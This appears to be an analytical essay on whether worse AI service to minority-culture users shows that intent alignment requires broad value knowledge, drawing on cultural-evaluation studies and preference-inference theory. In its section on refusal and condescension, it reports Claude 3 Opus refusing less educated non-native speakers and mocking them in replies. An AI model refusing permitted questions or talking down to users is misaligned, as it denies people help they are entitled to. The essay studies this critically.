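# Whether worse service for minority-culture users shows that intent alignment needs broad value knowledge

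## The argument from worse service to intent alignment

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, learn from written text, and some cultures have left far less of it than others. People from those cultures often get worse help. For example, an Iranian taxi driver might say at the end of a ride, "Be my guest this time." This is closer to a request for the fare than an offer of a free ride. The driver is following taarof, a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people make offers that they expect others to refuse, and a passenger who knows the custom insists on paying. An assistant that takes the passenger's role and responds with warm thanks has understood the words but not what the driver wants.

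*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl et al., 2025) tested five language models from 2024 on 450 role-plays, including this scene and others like it. When the situation called for taarof, the models replied as Persian etiquette expects 34 to 42% of the time, compared with 81.8% for native Persian speakers and 42.3% for people with no Iranian background, though each human group had only 11 members. A politeness classifier rated about 84% of Llama 3's replies as polite, but only 41.7% of those replies suited the situation, so rudeness does not explain the low score. Newer models may do better. The score also measures fit with etiquette, which is only a proxy for what a given driver wants, since some Iranian drivers presumably mean what they say.

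Cases like this are relevant to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. If an assistant cannot tell what the driver wants without knowing Persian manners and the concern for modesty and deference behind them, then working out any person's wishes may take rich knowledge of that person's culture and values. An AI that merely tries to do what its user wants would then be no easier to build than one that knows human values broadly.

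### Two targets for alignment

The usual definition of the narrower target comes from alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), which calls an AI, A, aligned with its operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano called this property intent alignment. The more specific name helps because "alignment" alone has had other meanings. Christiano had earlier used it for building systems that share human preferences and values.

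Christiano compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who is trying their hardest to do what H wants. On this view, alignment depends on motive, so an honest mistake about what H wants does not make the assistant misaligned. The assistant also does not need a theory of the good life or a view about what H ought to want.

Full value alignment is more demanding than intent alignment, because the AI must act on a correct account of human values in general, beyond one person's wishes. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) places both on a longer list of things an AI might align with: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences or interests, and finally values, where the agent does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. Full value alignment is the maximalist of two aims that Gabriel distinguishes. The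 minimalist aim is to tie an AI to some plausible scheme of values and avoid unsafe outcomes, while the maximalist aim is to find the correct or best scheme for a whole society or the world.

People expect intent alignment to be easier than value alignment because the AI can observe a particular person and ask them what they want. On Christiano's account, an aligned AI decides whether to ask by weighing how much the choice matters to the person, how sure it already is, and how annoying the question would be. Nobody has to write human values into the machine in advance, or settle which values to choose and who has the right to choose them, which Gabriel identifies as the two great difficulties of aligning with values.

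The alignment researcher Seth Herd has defended this expectation. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, Herd (2024) proposes that the central goal of artificial general intelligence, a system that can learn and reason about any topic, should be to do what its instructions meant and to check before acting. Herd compares such a system to a good employee. An employee told to raise sales of one product does not do it at the expense of another, because the boss might not want that. The employee also does not arrange a vacation for the boss without asking, even when quite certain that the boss longs for one. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd (2025) considers the approach harder than he did before, "but still probably easier than full value alignment."

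However, the employee in this picture already knows a great deal. Someone who sees unprompted that one product's sales should not eat into another's understands how businesses work and what bosses tend to mind. In a country with unfamiliar customs, the same employee would be just as willing to help but would lose much of their good judgment. The argument from worse service starts from this dependence of judgment on knowledge.

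### Knowing values and sharing them

A person can know someone's values without sharing them. An anthropologist, for example, may know what villagers hold sacred without holding any of it sacred. An intent-aligned AI has to know enough of the user's values to understand what the user is asking for. The only motive it needs is to help that user, whereas a fully value-aligned AI has to act on the values themselves.

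*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a device that brings about any outcome its owner manages to specify. The owner's mother is in a burning building, so the owner specifies a great distance between her and the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." His point bears on what a superintelligence would have to want. It sounds like the claim that serving one person's wish takes all of human values, and people have confused the two before. In a note from May 2024, Yudkowsky rejected the reading on which machines would find it hard to understand or predict human values.

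So the argument from worse service can't rest on Yudkowsky's conclusion, because the taxi case concerns only knowledge. A model that takes the driver at face value either doesn't know about taarof or fails to apply what it knows, and neither is evidence about whether it cares for the driver. The argument has to show that the required knowledge alone is demanding enough to cancel out whatever effort intent alignment saves elsewhere.

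### The argument in five premises

In this argument, a minority-culture user is a person whose culture is thinly represented in a model's training data, so even a citizen of a very large country can be one. A prior is the set of probabilities that a system assigns, before it takes in a person's own words or choices, to the things that person might want. Broad value knowledge is knowledge of what people care about across many areas of life and many communities, rather than the few facts needed for one request.

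1. Minority-culture users get worse service from AI systems than other users do.
2. Part of the worse service consists in misreading what these users want.
3. The misreading comes from missing cultural and value priors: the system starts with poor expectations about what such a person is likely to want and to care about.
4. Neither more data nor asking the user removes the need for such priors.
5. Such misreadings are failures of intent alignment, and the knowledge that would prevent them is broad enough to cancel the advantage that intent alignment has over full value alignment.

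The conclusion is that intent alignment is no easier to achieve than full value alignment.

The best argument for drawing a general conclusion about intent alignment from worse service to minority-culture users is that their cases expose a dependence that exists for everyone. When an American asks for help, the training data have already supplied most of the background the assistant needs to guess well, so the guess looks effortless. Without that background, the guess fails. On this view, the gap between users works like a natural experiment, because the assistant's background knowledge varies while its willingness to help stays the same. This is a clever use of the evidence, but cultures also differ in other ways, especially in language.

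The evidence for premise 1 goes beyond taarof. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) describes an experiment in which Indian and American participants wrote essays with or without autocomplete suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The suggestions increased the Americans' productivity more than the Indians'. They also led the Indian participants to write more like Americans, including in their choice of food. This supports premise 1 well and premise 2 only in part. A system that keeps suggesting the wrong dish has mispredicted what the writer was going to say, but a writer who accepts the suggestion may have been content with it. Other bad service involves no misunderstanding of the user, as when an assistant correctly identifies the tax rule a user is asking about but gets the rule wrong.

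Premise 3 doesn't distinguish knowledge of norms from knowledge of values, though someone can have one without the other. A norm is a specific expectation about behaviour in a community, such as refusing a first offer, while a value is a general concern that lies behind many norms, such as the wish to show deference. If a list of norms were enough to interpret the taxi driver correctly, the missing knowledge would be closer to such a list than to an account of what Iranians care about, and the step to broad value knowledge in premise 5 would be unsupported.

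Premise 4 must mean that a system needs these priors wherever they come from, that the data for some cultures may never be rich enough to supply them, and that a system without these priors could not determine what to ask or how to interpret the answer. It cannot mean that data do not help, because data are one source of a system's priors.

Premise 5, the step most open to objection, makes two claims. The first is that a misreading counts as a failure of intent alignment, but honest mistakes do not count as failures under Christiano's definition, which is based on motive. The second compares the difficulty of the two targets. Even if both required exactly the same knowledge, intent alignment would still be easier if it were at all difficult to decide whose values count and how to weigh them against each other. A defender of the premise therefore has to hold that knowledge makes up nearly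 all of the difficulty.

### Who has argued this

Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form, from worse service to the loss of intent alignment's advantage. The five premises are reconstructed from the work of writers who mostly had other purposes.

Gabriel comes closest to making this argument. He says an AI may need a complete model of human language and interaction to grasp the intention behind an instruction, including the culture, institutions and practices that let people understand implied meanings. He also says an advanced AI may need a robust grasp of human preferences and values just to align with intentions. These claims cover much of premises 3 and 5. But Gabriel does not start from unequal service, and he uses the passage to show that alignment with intentions is not enough, which is a weaker claim than that it is no easier.

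Gabriel draws here on *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), which treats instructions to an AI as contracts with gaps. Suppose a robot's reward covers only moving boxes across a room. When a vase turns up in its path, the robot knocks it over. A human mover whose contract also mentions only boxes walks around the vase, because courts and custom supply the missing term. That term depends on the situation. If the boxes hold urgent medical equipment, nobody cares about the vase, unless it is a sacred object and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will have to draw on norms from outside the reward. This favours the argument, but they also hold that embedding a community's particular norms and values in an AI is as impossible as writing a complete contract.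 They think the AI instead needs the ability to read and predict a community's norms, whatever their content. Being able to learn customs on arrival differs from already having broad value knowledge, and it might be a good deal easier to build.

A general version of this argument, without the cultural evidence, appears in online debate. A commenter on Herd's 2025 post argued that perfect instruction-following may be equivalent to alignment with the values of the principal, the person in charge, because the real target is what the principal's values imply they mean. Herd agreed that doing this perfectly would require a perfect understanding of those values, but replied that instruction-following tolerates mistakes much better, because the principal can say more and the AI can ask. The commenter's claim also concerns only one person's values, not humanity's. *The limits of corrigibility* makes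 the related argument that, outside a few simple examples, a strong form of corrigibility (an AI's acceptance of human correction) requires solving the problem of figuring out human values.

Three works on culture make related arguments, but none compares the difficulty of the two kinds of alignment. *How K-12 Teachers Adapt Generative AI to Local Classroom Demands* (2025) argues directly from poor service, holding that a system is not aligned if its users must continually make up for its gaps. *'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) claims that language models cannot learn cultural alignment from unguided deep learning alone, which resembles premise 4. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) criticize the practice of reducing many people's values to one number, arguing that average scores hide failures toward minority communities and failures to notice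 unclear intent.

### Rival explanations

Worse service has at least four other possible causes, and none of them requires an assistant to have broad value knowledge.

- Missing facts: the model may lack some particular piece of information, such as the rule about taxi fares, which a few sentences could supply.
- Weak language skill: the model may handle the user's language or dialect badly and so stumble over requests that have nothing to do with values.
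- Questions never asked: the assistant could have put a clarifying question to the user before acting, but, as Bao and colleagues argue, common training methods reward a confident answer even when the user's intent is uncertain.
- Knowledge that goes unused: Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, found that models could nearly always name a user's country after two hints in the conversation and still often gave temperatures or distances in units foreign to that country.

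More than one of these can affect a single reply. When Gohari Sadr and colleagues gave the same five models the taarof scenes in Persian instead of English, scores rose by 11 to 33 percentage points, so at least some of the models had more knowledge of taarof than their English answers showed.

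## Which failures are failures to read what the user wants

An assistant can serve someone from a thinly documented culture badly in at least four ways. It can get facts wrong, refuse or talk down to the person, handle their language poorly, or misunderstand what they are asking for. Researchers have found examples of all four, so premise 1, that minority-culture users get worse service, is well supported. Only the fourth kind bears on premise 2, that part of the worse service consists of misreading what these users want.

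To tell whether a bad answer came from misreading the user, it helps to ask whether the answer would have been just as bad if somebody had told the assistant exactly what the user wanted. If so, misreading the user was not the cause.

### Wrong facts

A request for Germany's 2021 GDP per capita in Eritrean nakfa leaves no doubt about what the user wants. In *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, Bui, Park and colleagues (2025) tested seven open-weight models on such requests, using 112 currencies for GDP and a range of traditional units for food prices and distances between cities. They scored answers by how close they were to the true figures, with 100 for perfect accuracy. Every model did best on GDP in US dollars, with an average score of 63. When asked in Turkish, Llama 3.3 70B scored 57 points lower for figures in Turkish lira than for figures in dollars. The largest models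 also did far worse with the currencies of poor countries than with those of rich ones.

Most of this deficit disappeared when the largest models reasoned step by step, starting from the dollar figure and converting it, although this raised the cost of an answer by up to 300% for nakfa. These models often had the figure and interpreted the request correctly but got the conversion wrong, so knowing what Eritreans care about would not have helped.

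### Refusal and condescension

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B the same questions after different short biographies of the supposed user. The biographies varied in education, command of English and country of origin, and the models also answered without any biography as a control. The questions were 817 from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ.

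On TruthfulQA, all three models were less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than in the control. On SciQ the losses were smaller, and GPT-4's were not statistically significant. Country of origin mattered less on its own. Among highly educated users from the United States, Iran and China, GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no differences, while Claude did significantly worse for Iranians. Claude also refused to answer less educated non-native speakers almost 11% of the time, against 3.61% in the control. The other two models refused these users no more often than in the control. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending, patronizing or mocking language, including imitations of broken English, in 43.74% of Claude's replies to less educated users.

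The questions were multiple choice, so it was always clear what the user wanted. In many of these cases Claude gave other users the right answer, so it had the facts. In one refusal, it wrote that the terminology seemed to be outside the user's life experience in a small village.

This is a problem for the argument from worse service, which depends on the assistant being equally willing to help everyone. Claude's willingness clearly varied. The argument also depends on the model having too few expectations about the user, and Claude seems to have had too many. It served less educated and non-native users better when it had no information about them, although it served some highly educated users better when it had that information.

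The study is limited evidence about real users. A language model wrote most of the biographies, and the researchers concede that it may have caricatured the people in them. Few users introduce themselves with a biography, though assistants that remember past conversations may hold similar information. The three models it tested are also long out of date. MIT News' *Study* presented the findings in February 2026 as new research on leading models, but nobody seems to have repeated the biography experiment on any newer model.

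The closest later study is *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025). It gave 15 models a standard test of emotional understanding, with a profile of the user stored in the assistant's memory. One question asks how Kevin will feel about an unexpected promotion, and the correct answer, joy, does not depend on who is asking. Each profile had an advantaged version, with wealth and good connections, and a disadvantaged one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.9% with no profile, 80.1% with advantaged profiles and 77.4% with disadvantaged ones. DeepSeek-R1 scored 84.9%, 81.6% and 76.6%, respectively.

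Several of the stronger models still favoured some users over others, but most of Claude's loss came from being given any profile at all. Qwen2.5 7B was an exception and did better with disadvantaged profiles. The profiles differ mainly in social position, so the results provide little evidence about culture. The models again only had to ignore the profile to avoid these differences.

### Weak language skill

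Many minority-culture users write in languages that models handle less well than English. For *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 requests for advice on topics such as health, business and education, based on real chats but without cultural detail. They put the requests to five small and mid-sized open models in six languages, collected ten answers to each, and had another language model grade the answers out of five. All five models did best in English. Their answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese.

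To check whether the grader was simply biased against Hindi, Jain and Chopra translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers originally written in English still scored higher.

The researchers also translated all the answers into English and asked the grader which culture each one reflected. It usually picked the culture associated with the language of the question. A Hindi speaker who asks for business advice may therefore get advice that assumes an Indian setting. That is often a sensible guess, but changing the language then also changes the culture the model assumes, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributes to the drop in quality.

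Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, found a way to separate language skill from access to cultural knowledge. If a model answers a question about Nepal worse in Nepali than in English, it may simply read Nepali badly. They therefore add a second comparison that involves language alone, and subtract one from the other:

1. They ask culture-specific questions in the local language and in English. The model's ability in the local language minus its ability in English is the LocalGap, which mixes language skill with access to cultural knowledge.
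2. They do the same with questions that need no local knowledge. This difference, the GlobalGap, reflects language skill only.
3. They subtract the GlobalGap from the LocalGap. The result, the KnowledgeGap, is positive if the local language gives better access to cultural knowledge than English does, once the general handicap is out of the way.

The two sets of questions may differ in difficulty, so subtracting raw percentages would mislead. Zhang and colleagues instead use the Rasch model from educational testing, in which the probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability on one set of questions in one language and b is the difficulty of the question, which they assume is the same in every language. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in English, a gap of −0.79 lowers its chance in the other language to 31%.

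The evaluation covered 13 locales, each with its own language, and about 80 models. The GlobalGap averaged −0.79 and was never positive, so every model was better at English than at the local language. The LocalGap was mixed. The KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of model-locale combinations. The averages below are ordered from the languages with the fewest digital resources to those with the most.

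| Languages | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | 0.22 | 0.77 |

A model with a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in English would have about a 23% chance in Telugu or Nepali if the question were culturally neutral, but about a 43% chance if it were about the local culture. So a model may know more about the local culture than its low scores in these languages suggest. The commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a small enough language handicap that they answered most culture-specific questions better in the local language, even before correcting for that handicap.

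This weakens the inference from bad service to missing cultural knowledge, with two caveats. The KnowledgeGap compares two languages, so a positive value does not show that the model knows enough about the culture in either. Translation may also inflate it. The neutral questions came from a test translated from English, while Zhang and colleagues had the culture-specific questions translated into English from the local language. Any loss in translation therefore lowers local-language scores on the neutral questions and English scores on the culture-specific ones, and both effects raise the KnowledgeGap. Native speakers checked the English versions and discarded poor ones, which should reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

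### Misread requests

*DialectLLM* (2026) gives an invented example of a real misreading that has little to do with values. A shopper tells an AI agent to buy red pants in size medium. An American would want trousers, and a British shopper would want underwear. If the agent buys trousers for the British shopper, it has misread the request, as premise 2 requires. But it lacked only the British meaning of "pants" and a clue to the user's dialect.

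The taarof tests also partly involve misreading. In 43.9% of cases, Gohari Sadr and colleagues asked the model to begin a ritual exchange itself, which tests Persian manners more than comprehension. In the rest, the model had to respond to someone else's taarof, as the passenger does in the taxi.

Korean indirect requests are a clearer case of failing to read what the user wants. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 57 Korean and 45 English items. Each item paired a picture of a social situation with a remark, and the model had to choose among four interpretations of the remark. In one Korean item, someone tells a driver, "I think that spot over there is empty." The correct reading is a suggestion to park there. The wrong options include a plain statement that the spot is empty, a reproach to the driver for missing it, and an instruction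 to run over and hold it. A model that chooses the plain statement has missed what the speaker wants.

Most models did worse in Korean. Gemini 3 scored 93% in English and 88% in Korean, GPT-5.2 scored 82% and 78%, and the much smaller Qwen3 8B scored 76% and 52%. HyperCLOVA, a commercial model with Korean-specific training, scored 78% and 79%.

These totals exaggerate the difference, because the Korean items were harder on average. The published scores imply that the English items divide evenly among three levels of indirectness, while only about a tenth of the Korean items belong to the easiest level. It is fairer to compare the models level by level:

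- At the middle level the remark contains a hint, as in "I wish we had some fresh air." Here GPT-5.2 scored 100% in English and 82% in Korean, and Qwen3 scored 93% and 48%.
- At the hardest level the remark does not mention the wanted action at all. Here GPT-5.2 did better in Korean, with 67% against 53%, and Qwen3 scored 44% against 40%.

Models therefore seem to have particular trouble with Korean hints, but very indirect requests are hard in both languages. There are so few items that GPT-5.2's deficit at the middle level is only a handful of questions, while Qwen3's is harder to attribute to chance.

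Kim and colleagues trace the Korean errors to limited knowledge of Korean food culture, collectivist norms and generational differences, and to words that imitate sounds or movements. This list mixes facts, norms and vocabulary, and they do not count how often each caused errors. Some test items also reveal little about a model's ability to read a situation. When the researchers swapped the pictures at random, Gemini 3 still chose the correct reading of 81% of the Korean remarks, so the words and answer options were often enough to identify the correct reading.

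Models do sometimes misread what people from less documented cultures want, so premise 2 is true. But there is much less evidence for it than for premise 1, and for Gemini 3 the Korean deficit is only a few items.

### What a comparison between users can show

Most of the evidence for both premises shows one model serving one user well and another badly. This comparison rules out the simplest explanation, that the model cannot do this kind of task at all. The difference must come from something about the second user or the way that user asks, but the comparison does not identify what it is.

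Researchers also face a trade-off in designing the comparison. Giving every user the same question with the same correct answer, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues did, controls for difficulty but leaves the model nothing cultural to interpret. Kim and colleagues used requests whose meaning depends on the culture, but each culture usually needs its own set of these, and one set may be harder than another. The red pants example avoids this problem because two users say the same words in the same situation and mean different things.

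Gohari Sadr and colleagues came close to this design when they removed the mention of Iran from their English scenes and changed nothing else. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3 scored about the same either way, whereas Llama 3's score fell by 11.7 points. The first three models apparently made little use of the country. Without the comparison, their low scores would have looked like simple ignorance of taarof.

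Even when the questions match, several other things tend to vary with culture, including fluency. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) translated Chinese users' real writing requests into English at controlled levels of fluency and tested 34 open-weight models on a sample of 5,000 prompts. Response quality rose by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five for each step up a four-point scale on a single aspect of fluency, such as vocabulary or spelling and punctuation. For comparison, a model ten times larger gained about 0.21 points.

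A user who writes imperfect English can therefore get worse help even if the model knows their culture well. But the study does not keep intent perfectly fixed. One aspect of fluency was content, and at its lowest level the researchers told the translating model to make the ideas vague. Some of the poor responses may be reasonable replies to requests that no longer contained enough information.

Differences in how a model treats groups also depend on how it learns who the user is. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of conveying a user's age, gender or race to seven models. For each one, they checked 24 combinations of task and trait for significant differences between groups. They found differences in 20 combinations when the user stated the trait explicitly, but in only one when the cue was a name in the system prompt,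 the instructions that a developer places before the conversation. With real conversation histories, which they consider the most realistic cue, they found differences in nine. Experiments with explicit biographies may therefore overstate the differences that occur in ordinary use. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion after comparing names, dialect, past dialogue and explicit labels.

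Finding no difference can be misleading as well. According to *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), when an earlier experiment asked Llama 3.1 8B to infer users' race from their conversations, dialect or names, the model mostly answered "White" unless the user had stated their race. A model that treats two users alike may therefore not have detected that they differ. Conversation histories also vary in topic, so an apparent difference between two groups may come from what their members had been discussing.

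### Countries as stand-ins for cultures

Most of these comparisons identify a culture with a country or its main language. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2025) criticizes several well-known tests for this. One groups Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label, and another treats Arabic as a marker of "Middle Eastern culture". National labels hide ethnic, linguistic and religious differences, and they overlook people who live outside the country.

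A national label such as "Indian" can hide large regional differences. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked five people in each of five Indian regions about everyday customs, and accepted an answer for a region when at least four of the five agreed. Every region had an accepted answer to 132 of the questions, but all five regions gave the same answer to only 52 of those (39.4%). For example, the usual gift for new parents was jewelry in the north, bangles in the south, and clothes in the east and west. Five people are a small sample for a region of tens of millions, and the researchers counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as disagreement. Still, some differences are plainly real, such as a harvest festival that involves bull-taming in the south and kite flying in central India.

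The researchers then asked eight models about customs in a named region. Depending on the model, 13.4 to 20.9% of the answers were fully correct, and most of the rest were partly correct. When the question named no region, the models chose central and northern customs 30 to 40% more often than expected. A user from eastern India could therefore get poor service from a model that does well on a test of "Indian culture".

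Borders also cause trouble by dividing a people. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026) concerns the upland communities of southwestern China, Myanmar, Thailand and Laos, whose ties of kinship, language and ritual cross state borders. In the 1950s China began sorting its population into what became 56 official groups, and a people with one official name there may have a different name, or no official standing, in a neighbouring country. A model trained mostly on official descriptions may classify such people by the state's categories.

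Researchers have begun to test models' knowledge of minorities and peoples within countries. *CURE* (2025) includes 3,766 questions about regional, ethnic and religious groups in 145 countries, and *MyCulture* (2025) covers the several ethnic communities of Malaysia. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues built a test about the Igbo of Nigeria from indigenous sources and had native speakers verify it. They found that fluency and cultural knowledge do not always go together. Asking in Igbo mainly made the models' language worse, and only Gemini 2.0 Flash showed more cultural knowledge in Igbo than in English. This suggests that the local-language advantage Zhang and colleagues found is of little practical use for some peoples. It does not contradict their finding, because they did not include Igbo and found the advantage only after correcting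 for language skill.

*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) describes an audit of Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. Rufus's answers were significantly more often incorrect when the question was in African American, Indian or Singaporean English than when it was in standard American English. This is good evidence that a deployed chatbot gives worse service to a minority within the United States, but an incorrect answer may come from misreading the question or from getting the facts wrong, and the audit's measure of correctness doesn't distinguish the two.

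## Why reading one person's intent needs a prior

Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Write to my colleague and say I can't come to dinner on Saturday." The user may want a plain refusal, or an indirect one that expresses regret and hints at a reason to protect the relationship. The wording fits both, so the assistant has to choose based partly on what it expected before it read the request. This is the theoretical case for premise 3, which attributes misreadings to missing cultural and value priors. It applies to any system that infers intentions, regardless of how current models score on tests.

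### Bayes' rule for intent

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows how much depends on those expectations:

P(goal | request) ∝ P(request | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior. P(request | goal) is the likelihood, the probability that a person with that goal would use those words. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so each goal's product must be divided by the sum of the products for all the goals to get probabilities that add up to 1. A language model does not explicitly carry out this calculation, but a system that weighs evidence well should reach roughly the same answers.

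The following numbers are illustrative. People who want a plain refusal would word the request this way with probability 0.5, and people who want an indirect one with probability 0.4. The assistant's default prior, used when it has no information about the user, is 0.9 for a plain refusal and 0.1 for an indirect one. But in the user's community, 70% of people who ask for such a message want an indirect refusal.

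| | Default prior | Prior that fits the community |
|---|---|---|
| Prior: plain, indirect | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.7 |
| Prior × likelihood: plain, indirect | 0.45, 0.04 | 0.15, 0.28 |
| Probability after the request: plain, indirect | 92%, 8% | 35%, 65% |

With the default prior, the assistant would write a plain refusal, which would be wrong for 65% of the people in this community who send this request. With a prior that fits the community, it would write an indirect refusal, which would be wrong for 35%. The request and the assistant's willingness to help are the same in both cases. Even the better prior leaves many errors because people within the community differ.

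The prior matters so much here because the wording is weak evidence, but stronger evidence can overcome a bad prior. Suppose the assistant starts from the default prior and finds independent clues, each twice as likely to come from someone who wants an indirect refusal as from someone who doesn't. Three clues raise the probability of an indirect refusal from 8% to 42%, and a fourth raises it to 59%. The answer to a direct question could raise it as much at once. So an assistant with a poor prior usually needs more evidence, and it makes an error when it doesn't get enough.

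If a system gives a goal a prior of zero, no evidence can ever recover it, because zero times any likelihood is still zero. A prior of 0.001 is enough to avoid this, since three independent clues, each ten times likelier under that goal than under the alternative, would raise its probability to about 50%. A language model that can produce almost any text will rarely treat a goal as strictly impossible, but never considering the goal has the same practical effect. For example, an assistant that sorts replies to invitations into acceptances and refusals cannot recognize a refusal that the sender expects the host to override.

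Premise 3 is only about priors, but cultural knowledge can also enter through the likelihood. In the taxi scene, the driver's goal is easy to guess, since drivers nearly everywhere want their fare. Suppose an assistant gives that goal a prior of 95%, and assumes that drivers who want the fare say "Be my guest" 1% of the time and drivers offering a free ride say it 50% of the time. It will conclude that the ride is probably free (72%). If it knows that Iranian drivers who want the fare also say it 50% of the time, it will conclude that the driver almost certainly wants the money (95%). Both calculations use the same prior over what the driver wants, and they differ only in what the assistant knows about how people talk.

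This is a problem for premise 3 as it stands, because taarof is one of the clearest cases of misreading, and a better prior over what drivers want would do little to fix it. A defender can widen the premise to cover all the background knowledge a system brings to a request, including knowledge of how people express their wants. That makes the premise more plausible but less about values.

### Why watching people is not enough

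Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a system cannot work out what a person wants from observation alone, however long it watches them. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do, therefore also needs background assumptions.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person in two parts. A reward function, R, represents how much the person values each action in each situation. A planner, p, turns those values into behaviour, including the person's biases and mistakes. The result is a policy, π = p(R), which specifies what the person does in every situation. They make the observer's task as easy as possible by assuming that the observer already knows the whole policy and only has to split it into planner and reward.

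This turns out to be impossible without further assumptions, because for any policy and any reward function there is a planner that connects them. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that produces π whatever the reward. If a user always sends indirect refusals, for example, all of these explanations fit:

- The user values nothing and is following a fixed rule.
- The user values sending each of these messages for its own sake, and always picks the option they value most.
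- The user dislikes sending each of these messages, and always picks the option they value least.

All three predict exactly the same messages, so watching the user send more of them will not help tell the three apart. The mistake could also be serious. An AI's regret is how far it falls short of the best it could have done for the person. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the AI does on the person's behalf, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour would make its regret at least half of the worst possible.

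Armstrong and Mindermann find that the problem remains even if we prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit the same data. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Explanations like the three above are among the simplest available, because a short program can build each one from the policy. And if a planner and reward (p, R) explain the behaviour, so does the pair (−p, −R), in which the person values the opposite of everything and plans in the opposite way. Adding two minus signs hardly lengthens the program, so simplicity gives almost no reason to choose one pair over the other.

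The point about minus signs is hard to dispute. Armstrong and Mindermann's other claim, that the sensible explanation of a person is much more complex than the absurd ones, is less certain. They support it with qualitative arguments and call it a conjecture. The sensible explanation might be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, just as the laws of physics are complicated but may be the shortest account of events in the world.

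They argue partly from culture, citing a 1984 study by the psychologist Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. One observer might see someone who spends a month's wages on a wedding gift as a victim of social pressure, while another might see a person getting what they want. An observer who applies the wrong culture's idea of a sensible choice may therefore misjudge what the giver values, which favours premise 3.

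But the theorem requires only a more modest prior. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share some assumptions about how others choose, because people often agree about who is being irrational. They hope a minimal set of such assumptions, with enough data, would let a system infer the rest. One candidate is that people usually try to get what they value, which rules out the reversed explanation for both Iranians and Americans.

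*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers two such assumptions for an observer watching someone who is still learning how to get what they want. One is that the learner's average shortfall, compared with the best fixed strategy, shrinks toward zero. The other is that the learner gradually comes to choose better options more often than worse ones. Under each assumption, the paper either proves guarantees for methods of inferring the learner's preferences or proves that such guarantees are impossible. Neither assumption refers to the learner's culture.

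### Davidson on shared beliefs and values

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued for a much stronger requirement. In the essays collected in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), he holds that nobody can interpret another person without sharing many of that person's beliefs and values.

He starts from the claim that beliefs, desires and meanings are hard to separate. Suppose a climber wants to see into the next valley. An easy mountain may offer the view, a harder one certainly does, and she climbs the harder one. If an observer knows that she ranks seeing the view from the harder mountain exactly halfway between seeing it and missing it from the easy one, the observer can infer that she gives the easy one at most an even chance of offering the view. Without knowing how she ranks these outcomes, the observer cannot tell whether she doubts that the easy mountain has the view or simply doesn't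 mind a hard climb. When people speak, the observer also has to work out what their words mean.

Davidson's solution is the principle of charity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides it into two assumptions, that the speaker mostly reasons logically (the principle of coherence) and that the speaker mostly responds to the same features of the world as the interpreter would (the principle of correspondence). If a speaker of an unknown language calls out "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit runs past, the interpreter can guess that the word has to do with rabbits only by assuming that the speaker has noticed the rabbit too.

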